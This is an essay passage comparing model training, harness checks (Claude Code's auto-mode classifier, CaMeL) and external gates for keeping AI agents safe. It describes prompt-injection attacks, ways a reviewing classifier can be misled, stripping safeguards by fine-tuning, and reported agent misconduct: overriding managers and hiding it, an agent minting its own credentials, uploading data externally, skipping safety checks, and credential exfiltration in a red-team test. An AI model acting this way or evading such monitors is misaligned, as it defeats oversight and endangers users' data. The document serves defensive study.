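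Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario by testing it on some of the models, so the numbers don't show how often this happens in offices or which model is safest. They do show that the same model can obey its manager in one run and override them in the next. They also show a trained tendency that is only partly what a manager would want, since most models were honest about interfering but still interfered. Google has published no behavioural specification comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but one scenario, developed partly by testing it on Gemini, can't establish whether that explains Gemini's secrecy.

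Training can make misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that punishing a model for deceptive behaviour may teach it to deceive more carefully. OpenAI instead has the model read and reason about a specification against scheming, hoping it will behave well for the right reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found a related danger in training on the test. Measured misbehaviour fell, but results on their broader audit did not improve, so the test had become less useful as a warning.

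Defenders of the model layer reply that limits outside the model fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that such failures call for more complete enforcement that also covers shared services and indirect routes. That is reasonable, but engineers would then have to find every gap before a persistent agent does, and they have more time to do so if the model rarely looks for gaps.

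### Harm the model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email, for example, may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

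Their claim was narrower than the essay's title suggests. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they said the argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and said outright that aligning models was not useless. Cullen's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, differed little in substance. Cullen argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help anyone choose between the two.

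Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, extend the objection to agents and make it much stronger. They argue that an action is safe only if it uses no authority beyond what the user granted. A command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user allowed it, and they say the model never sees what authority the user granted. They conclude that action safety "cannot be installed in weights" and that a check outside the model must enforce it.

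Models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the same models without that training, because they had learned to react to suspicious-looking words. In one test, the training made a model more likely to carry out a disguised request. Frontier models without this training used only the access they needed on fewer than 15 percent of requests, even with no attacker involved. One reason is that powerful tools often need fewer details. For example, a model can use a tool that works on a whole account without working out which folder the user meant.

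The conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. Anthropic and OpenAI also found that narrow training teaches shortcuts, and both got better results by broadening the training. A model also usually has some information about A, because the user's request is evidence of what the user allows and a system prompt can state the limits. In the experiment on least-privilege training, the trained and untrained models received the same written rules, and the trained one scored 34 points higher on safe success. This suggests that training can make a model respect limits better, at least when they are written down.

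Cases are harder when nobody has given the model the context it needs. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), Anthropic gives the example of an agent that responds to a user's request to "organize my files" by deleting apparent duplicates and rebuilding the folders. The company concedes that an agent can lack the context to act well even when its goals match the user's. A model can sometimes get the missing context by asking, as it could in the branch case, but only if it notices that something is missing. Asking a phisher doesn't help, because the phisher will lie.

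### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and continue the training, which can undo dispositions that earlier training created. OpenAI has undone such dispositions in its own model. To test the instruction ranking, Guo and colleagues needed an attacker that wouldn't refuse, so they started from a version of GPT-5 fine-tuned to remove its safety guardrails. Limiting a model's abilities instead of its inclinations doesn't solve the problem either. *No More, No Less* (2026), which proposes such limits, acknowledges that further training can often recover the suppressed abilities.

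The risk that someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards matters little for a company that uses a closed model over the internet, because its users and attackers can't retrain the weights. It matters a great deal for deliberate misuse of open models, but the harness is just as vulnerable there. A person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model also runs the harness and the sandbox, and can remove their checks too. The checks that survive are on systems someone else controls, such as a server that refuses to delete a branch without the right credential.

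Narayanan and Kapoor now rely mainly on defences of that kind. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they wrote that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access gains little time. They would use that time to build society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience: security testing for hospitals and power grids, for instance, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call alignment "only one part" of a broad set of defences and say that resilience must become central. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a role for training, as they did in 2024, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, including to people who have no interest in keeping the safeguards.

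## The case for putting safety in the harness

A company that uses a closed model can't retrain it, but can usually choose or configure the harness and add safety measures there. These measures range from a written instruction to designs that prevent text on a web page from adding any action to the agent's plan.

### Instructions, rules and approvals

A rule in the system prompt is the weakest of these measures because it works only if the model follows it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques the harness can use to make that somewhat more likely, though neither guarantees it. The harness can repeat the user's task after any outside text, and it can mark or encode that text so that its origin stands out.

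A harness can also enforce rules itself. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For a payment agent, a rule might be triggered by a transaction, check whether the amount exceeds a limit, and if so require the user's confirmation. A team could write a similar rule for deleting branches on the server. But someone has to anticipate the event and describe the condition in terms that software can test, so the condition can't be "the user didn't mean this branch".

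Many rules therefore end by asking a person for approval. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, pausing before it ran a command or changed a file. In principle this is a strong check, because the user knows what the request meant. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts, and that paid testers in a study missed most of the dangerous ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) points out that users think of permissions in terms of files, such as letting Claude change anything in one folder, while the prompts show long, opaque commands. By June 2026 about half of the active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically.

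Approving a whole plan takes one decision instead of dozens. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste unrelated to safety. Plans are also written in ordinary language, and approving one doesn't by itself make the agent follow it.

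### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model replaces the person who approves each action. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026.

Most actions never reach this reviewing classifier, because auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and sends only the third to the classifier. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with whatever the user has permanently approved. The harness allows these immediately. It also allows the second tier, edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. The third tier is everything else: shell commands, web requests, outside services, changes elsewhere on the machine and the launching of other agents. The branch deletion falls into this tier, so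 the classifier has to approve it.

Users' approval rules could undermine the scheme. Somebody who has approved every command in a general-purpose programming language has in effect approved everything, and the most dangerous actions would never reach the classifier. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on, though Anthropic admits that its list of them will inevitably be incomplete.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model gives a one-token answer, block or allow, and is told to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the model reads the same input again with only the final instruction changed, and reasons before deciding. Since most of the input is the same, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. The second stage cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but also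 lets more dangerous actions through.

Both stages apply the same written criteria. The classifier must judge an action by its real effect, so a script counts as whatever it would do when run. It must also treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. An organisation can edit the lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository in which the agent is working. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier is never supposed to approve. A user who wants one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

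The harness shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose because the agent could use it to mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because hostile text can enter the session through them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, the classifier never reads it. But if the agent follows the instruction, the classifier sees an attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

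A drawback of this design is that the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Later versions recover some facts without relying on the agent's account. Anthropic now shows the classifier the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and the classifier checks whether a destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

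The agent still reads the hostile file, so a separate filter scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to any that look like a prompt injection.

Subagents, which another agent launches to do part of a task, need further checks. A subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier watching only the subagent would mistake them for the user's wishes and treat the actions that followed from them as authorised. Auto mode therefore compares the delegated task with the user's request at the handover, and can refuse to hand the task over. It checks again when the subagent finishes, because a prompt injection may have taken over the subagent partway through. If the record of the subagent's actions looks suspicious, the harness still passes on the results but attaches a warning.

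### Separating planning from reading

Auto mode is a probabilistic check, which some security specialists think is the wrong kind of defence against an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent.

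In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models so that its safety doesn't depend on detecting attacks. A privileged model plans the work and holds the tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a reference to the summary, which it can use to have the software display the summary.

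In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, pointed out a weakness in this design. Hidden text can't make the privileged model call a new tool, but it can corrupt the quarantined model's answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes may be able to redirect the document. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the design formally and also finds that an injection can't add a tool call but can change the content of a message that the plan sends.

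Their own system, CaMeL, turns the plan into a program and tracks where every value in the program came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the branches that a notes file marks as finished. From that request alone, before anything has opened the notes, the privileged model would write something like this:

```
notes = read_file("branch-notes.txt")
finished = ask_quarantined_model("Which branches are finished?", notes)
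for name in finished:
    delete_remote_branch(name)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the quarantined model's answer in `finished`, and the privileged model never sees it. A line hidden in the notes can't make the agent email the source code to a stranger, because the program contains no such step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing paths runs, but can't add a new one.

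The hidden line could still put a release branch on the list. To guard against that, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `finished` counts as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. This team's policy might allow a deletion only if the branch's name came from the user or from a file that outsiders can't edit. Otherwise the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user.

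Labels can therefore limit approval prompts to the calls that need them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents using such labels needed less human approval to complete the same number of tasks.

CaMeL protects against prompt injection but not against the model misunderstanding the user. If the user makes the vaguer request to "clean up old branches", the privileged model might write a program that deletes them from the server. Every value in the program would come from the user or the server, so a policy based on where values come from would not block it. Auto mode is more likely to catch that mistake, because its classifier compares the action with the request.

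A plan in the form of a program also permits a stricter kind of plan approval. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any of it runs. Their software works out the paths that execution could take and tests them against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One such rule is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬recipient_tainted)

which means that on all paths (A) and at every step (G), a call that sends money must not have a recipient derived from untrusted data. The notation can also express rules about order, for instance that an agent must confirm an alert before it cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL's own policies, which look at one call at a time, are badly suited to that. If some path breaks a rule, the software describes it to the model, which can then repair the program. The method treats loops cautiously and so rejects some safe programs.

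### The cost in completed tasks

The CaMeL paper described its system as effectively solving AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, and Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, an account by one of the project's funders, says it could handle most of its intended tasks. Later tests found lower completion rates. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the harmless runs with one model and 71 percent with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 percent with each. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all 97 of the benchmark's harmless tasks. CaMeL completed 29 of them, and SecureClaw, which lets the model keep choosing steps as it goes, completed 59. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in that comparison. Both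 tests come from teams presenting a rival system, and the banking sample is small, but in both the full version of CaMeL failed at more than half of the harmless tasks.

The policies account for only part of the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance, and it still lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most failures happened because the privileged model had fixed its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that one too, but under CaMeL the program must already allow for it. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same limit in plan-first designs generally, except those that allow some replanning or restricted feedback.

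Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out responses to whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The average program contained about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. Policies are also hard to write for such an agent, because a click at a given point may log the user in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen.

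Stronger models lose less. In the maintenance test, the average loss for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, was 13.4 points.

Several successors from 2026 try to recover the lost tasks. With the agent's checks always on, Garby and colleagues' system completed 75 percent of the banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's figure. Its planner can declare, before reading anything, that certain outside data may be trusted for a specific purpose, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. That permission also let through the only attacks that succeeded, 2 out of 1,296, both on a task in which the user had told the agent to do what a file said. Labels can't solve that case because the user had authorized the agent to follow the file.

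Zhou and colleagues' agent writes programs in Haskell, and a type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that would break the policy. The agent can read some data and then write more code under the same restrictions, so it doesn't have to foresee everything. Zhou and colleagues report that it completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but Garby and colleagues cite a much narrower lead for the same project, 8 of 21 tasks against 7.

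Peters-Gill and colleagues show that agents that delegate to each other can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each one, because outside text that one agent has gathered can reach the next as part of its instructions. Auto mode's handover check addresses the same problem. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits every handover into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of data, which the receiving planner can't read. This lowers performance by another 3.2 points on average. Anthropic's check relies on a model to recognise bad handovers, whereas multi-CaMeL rules out one kind altogether, provided the interpreter tracks the labels correctly.

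### Context and speed

Supporters of putting safety in the harness argue that the harness has the user's words, the session history and the proposed action in one place. A server that receives a deletion request does not receive the user instruction that led to it, such as "clean up old branches".

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, argue against filters that sit around the agent, because such a filter can examine the next tool call but has no record of the poisoned web page that led to it. Their own system works inside the harness, where it tags each piece of text with its origin, examines riskier calls more thoroughly, limits which tools the agent may use, and saves the agent's state at intervals. These parts share what they find, so after a confirmed attack the harness returns to a saved state and tightens the limits on tools. Compared with an unprotected harness, the system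 reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38 percent and successful attacks by about 42 percent on average, which is useful but far from the guarantee that CaMeL aims for.

Designers still have to decide how much of this context to give a reviewer. Lin and colleagues show their reviewing model the agent's recent reasoning, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its own reviewer.

A harness can also be fixed faster than a model. Only someone who can train a model can remove its bad habits, but an operator can add a rule to the harness the same day. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack it for two weeks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the repository and how to handle its data, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. These changes didn't require retraining the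 agent's model. An administrator can also forbid a type of action across a whole organisation by changing a setting.

### A layer built to be modified

NVIDIA sees the same flexibility as a reason not to rely on the harness, arguing that a layer designed to be modified "cannot reliably enforce controls against its own modification". It cites DeepSeek Harness, in which developers can replace core behaviours with plugins. It adds that safety logic in a harness contains assumptions about model behaviour that become outdated as models improve.

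Auto mode is open to both criticisms. One of its rules blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, so the classifier protects the same settings that configure it. Anthropic also tuned the classifier to mistakes it had seen its models make, and the next model may make different ones. Frequent changes can also cause accidental damage. Zhou and colleagues cite a faulty update in March 2026 that let some commands past Claude Code's permission rules. SAFEHARNESS doesn't answer the objection either, because Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the harness's code.

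The objection fits CaMeL less well. NVIDIA writes that every control in the harness still depends on how the model will behave, but CaMeL's policies give the same result for the same call and labels no matter how badly an attacker has fooled the quarantined model. CaMeL also doesn't assume that models can resist hidden instructions, so it has no such assumption to become outdated, and better planners have made it more useful. It is more vulnerable to changes in the tools, because its policies can be applied to an email to a named address but not to a click on a screen.

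CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter being correct and staying correct. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values and doesn't track the surrounding code that restarts failed attempts. The agent can't rewrite the interpreter unless someone gives it a tool that can reach those files, but developers can, and their mistakes weaken the guarantee.

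Garby and colleagues address this by proving the harness correct. They wrote their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved a theorem about the program that calls the model. Roughly, the theorem states that changing the untrusted input can't change the probabilities of what happens in the trusted part of the system, except by keeping the program from finishing. A developer can still modify this harness, but the guarantee applies to the modified version only if it passes the proof checker. The proof doesn't cover data that a plan has declared trusted, and it depends on someone labelling the data sources correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

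Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reduce the amount of software that has to stay unmodified. Their agent sends its actions as Scala code to a separate server, which runs only code that a strict compiler accepts. They trust the compiler, their own library, the software that runs the checked code and an optional local model for confidential text. They treat the agent's model and the rest of its harness as untrusted, even if that harness is Claude Code. A developer can therefore rebuild the harness without weakening the check, as long as the agent has no other tools that reach the same files. This meets NVIDIA's objection, but only by moving the check out of the agent's process, which makes it a gate.

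## The case for gates outside the agent

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although any of them might be hostile and could run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what such a computer would need. A company that uses an AI agent has much the same problem, because the agent writes and runs programs that nobody has read, using an account with real permissions.

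### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the branch case, the agent's row might contain "read" in the column for the release branch and "read, write, delete" in the column for the agent's own working branch.

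Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small.

A Honeywell system of the time failed this test. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also put little faith in testing security by hiring experts to break in. Every known team had succeeded, and if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown.

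Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) drew design principles from experience with such systems. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permissions may have changed since. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake.

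They also argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. By this standard, a credential that permits only named operations is better than a list of forbidden commands in a harness.

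### One deletion, checked on the way out

Suppose a team lets its agent change one working branch and wants to keep every other branch on the server. The agent misreads the instruction "clean up old branches" and asks to delete the release branch.

A policy gate can refuse the request before anything runs. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a standard for such gates and calls the method pre-action authorisation. Each agent has a signed list of its permissions and limits. The harness pauses before every tool call and sends the call to a policy engine, which works through a fixed series of tests. Adapted to the branch, and leaving out a step about how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, they would look like this:

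```
if the agent's permissions are not active:    deny
if they do not include branch deletion:       deny
if no policy covers branch deletion:          deny
if the branch is not the working branch:      deny
otherwise:                                    allow
```

If the engine is unavailable, the answer is also "deny". No model takes part in the decision, so the answer is the same even if the agent has convinced itself that the deletion is justified. The hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds, much less than most tool calls take, and it signs a record of every decision.

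The harness still has to call the engine. Uchibeke's guarantee assumes that the software running the agent is uncompromised and never skips the check. The engine also evaluates each call as the harness presents it. If the agent puts the deletion in a script and calls a tool to run the script, the engine may receive only a request to run a program.

The script still needs a credential that the server accepts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the online version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub token away from the agent. Inside the sandbox, Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks each Git operation, for instance that it pushes only to the configured branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Git deletes a remote branch through a kind of push, so an attempt to delete the release branch should fail at the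 proxy, whether it came from a tool call or a script.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why a narrow token inside the sandbox wasn't enough. In an early version of its hosted agents, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read them. Giving the token fewer permissions would have helped, but it relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. Anthropic instead moved the tokens where the code couldn't reach them. This prevents theft but not misuse, because the agent can still ask a proxy to act for it. The release's safety therefore depends on the proxy's check on the branch.

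The script might look for another credential, such as the user's own login key elsewhere on the laptop, but limits on file access can stop it from reading the key. The sandbox in Claude Code normally lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and the user can also block access to particular paths. The operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts, including scripts. Because the default settings prevent changes to the folder with the keys but still allow reads, someone has to remember to block access to it.

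A network allowlist, which lists the addresses the sandbox may contact, can force Git's traffic through the proxy so that a script can't contact the server directly. In a strict setup that Anthropic documents, the container has no network connection, and its code can reach other machines only through a proxy on the host. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent could send out any key it could read, and without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

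### Three strengths of isolation

Anthropic isolates its agents in three different ways, depending on where they run and who uses them.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent can still damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | The project folder | Users must understand commands to judge exceptions |
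| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's desktop | Folders the user has shared with it | Starting a whole second operating system |

The container protects Anthropic and its other customers more than it protects the user, because the agent never reaches the user's computer. It is the safest of the three for the user, but it is also the least useful because nothing in it lasts beyond the session.

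A coding agent has to work on the programmer's own files. Claude Code's sandbox starts quickly, and it cut permission prompts by 84 percent because commands that stay inside it need no approval. If the user agrees, a process outside the sandbox can still run a command without it, so part of the protection depends on the user being able to read commands and paying attention. According to Anthropic, the sandbox restricts shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tools, its hooks or the servers that connect it to other software, unless the user puts the whole process behind one boundary. The default set-up therefore lacks complete mediation by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard.

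Cowork's users can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave them a boundary with no exceptions to approve. The virtual machine has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user has chosen. An administrator can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit its files but not delete them. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. At first the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside it could grant an exception, but Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside, so Claude can help diagnose a failed start, but the code that Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

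### Microsoft's incidents and NVIDIA's rule

Azure SRE Agent investigates and fixes faults in companies' cloud systems. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led the company to rebuild the agent.

In one test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent arranged a new login for itself, a researcher completed it, and the agent saved the resulting credentials. Another time it had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free website that extracts text. It also found a customer's password in a code repository and stored it in its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. In the last incident, the agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after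 the third, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case that had turned out well.

Mehta and Agarwal conclude that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, which they summarize as "The environment is the policy." Microsoft had kept the harness, the credentials and the agent's code on one machine, where the agent could read the harness's source and might have changed it. The harness now runs separately, and each agent's code runs in its own small virtual machine, with outgoing connections blocked unless a rule allows them. Microsoft chose virtual machines because containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.

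The agent's programs no longer receive credentials either. When Git requests one, it gets a handle that works only at a proxy on the boundary. The proxy exchanges the handle for a real credential only if the request belongs to the current tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation. Each handle can be used only once. A handle for updating the working branch wouldn't let the agent delete the release branch, and if it expired, the agent would have no login process to rebuild.

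Several people share one agent, so Microsoft also had to stop junior employees from using the agent's wider permissions. Before the model starts to reason, the system loads tools, memories and credentials based on the role of the person asking, so the agent can never have more authority than that person.

NVIDIA generalises this arrangement as "Above proposes; below decides", which it explains to mean that no model, harness, tool or memory may grant itself authority. In its scheme, the runtime, which is the environment that enforces the limits, exists before the agent does. The harness starts inside the runtime, and any subagent gets a smaller runtime with limits it can't raise. If the harness set up the sandbox after starting, it could also run without it. NVIDIA treats any route around the checks as a design defect, which amounts to requiring complete mediation.

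NVIDIA also lets warning signs, such as an anomaly score, reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. Microsoft may be moving away from this rule. Its production agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete at all. Mehta and Agarwal find this too blunt because restarting a test machine needs approval just as restarting a critical one does. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, and lets low-risk actions run unattended. This fits NVIDIA's rule only if removing the need for human approval doesn't count as increasing the agent's authority. If the guard wrongly scores an action as low-risk, the action will run without the approval it now needs.

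### Speed and force limits on a robot arm

Makers of industrial robots already separate the program that chooses a movement from the controls that limit it. The program may command a fast swing across the work area, but safety-rated controls compare the arm's actual speed and position with limits an engineer has set, and stop the arm if it exceeds them.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the current international standard for the robots themselves. It covers speed monitoring, software limits on where the arm may move, and limits on power and force for robots that work near people. The new edition divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, robots too weak to pose a significant hazard have lighter requirements, while nearly all others must meet the usual higher ones.

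Universal Robots provides its arms with limits on the position and speed of each joint, and with "safety planes", invisible walls that the arm may not cross. Its *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that each function meets Performance Level d with a category 3 design, in which a single fault should not disable the protection. The new standard also accepts other designs that are reliable enough. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an article about the draft by the robot controls maker KEBA, gives one threshold as a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a robot running continuously would average one such failure about every 258 years.

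No agent's gate has a comparable number. The robot figure describes how often parts fail, but a policy gate usually fails because somebody wrote the wrong rule or left a route uncovered, and a failure rate per hour doesn't measure that.

Robots can have the same problem. Universal Robots warns that wrongly chosen safety settings can leave hazards in place, and that its safety system doesn't protect or monitor the gripper or tool on the end of the arm, so an arm that stays within its speed limit may still be holding a blade. The standard therefore does not use the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can verify only a particular application as safe for working alongside people. Similarly, a sandbox may be safe for one agent's job but unsafe once somebody adds a tool.

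### A limit that ignores the cause

The best argument for a gate is that its limit holds whether a bad request comes from a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A reviewing classifier would have had no grounds to flag the transfer, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on network access and readable files would have prevented the leak.

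This is one reason Anthropic tells developers to contain an agent through its environment first and then steer the model's behaviour. It also says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain more access. Mehta and Agarwal agree that better models will make mistakes less often, but that the remaining mistakes will be no less harmful.

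Uchibeke reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost anything, 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, despite a $5,000 prize. But Uchibeke describes the hardest policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so it allowed no transfers at all. The contest confirms that persuading the model doesn't change what the gate allows, but it reveals little about a bank that needs its agent to make some transfers. Uchibeke also founded the company that sells the system.

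People can also inspect a gate before they rely on it. A reviewer can read the policy for the branch and work out which requests it would allow, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Anthropic published its sandbox code so that outsiders could check it.

Modern gates fall short of Anderson's standard here. A five-line policy is easy to check, but it relies on an operating system or a virtual machine to stop the agent from bypassing it. Anderson rejected a supervisor with 300,000 instructions as too large to verify, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code. Anthropic instead prefers widely used components that have withstood years of attack, and reports that these held and the flaws were in its own additions. That is sensible engineering advice, but Anderson thought that surviving attacks could never show a system was secure.

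### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Someone has to write the gate's policy, and Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that people make errors when they must translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language. The team has to turn "don't delete anything we still need" into branch names that the gate can check.

Refusing by default at least exposes many of these errors, because the agent stops and someone has to correct the rule. Software can also write some of the policies. Uchibeke supplies 21 ready-made policies for common tasks such as refunds and merging code, and cites a project in which leading models predicted the right policy for a web-browsing agent more than 94 percent of the time. A person would still have to find the remaining errors. Another system that Uchibeke cites learns its policies from records of past behaviour, so it adapts better but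 lacks the guarantees of a fixed rule.

A gate also can't prevent harm from an action it has to permit. If the agent's job is to delete finished branches, its credential must allow some deletions, and the agent may choose the wrong branch. Microsoft's agent was authorized to shut down the virtual machine. After a leak through an approved address, Anthropic began to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function of the service at that address, including uploads.

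Defenders of gates respond by narrowing permissions, as Microsoft does with handles that cover one operation. Narrow permissions still don't prevent harm that builds up over several calls. For example, an agent with a $100 limit on each payment can make fifty payments. Uchibeke's current version checks each call separately, but a draft of the next version keeps running totals. Mehta and Agarwal concede that no policy can decide from the command alone when the right answer depends on circumstances, so they are adding a guard that uses judgment.

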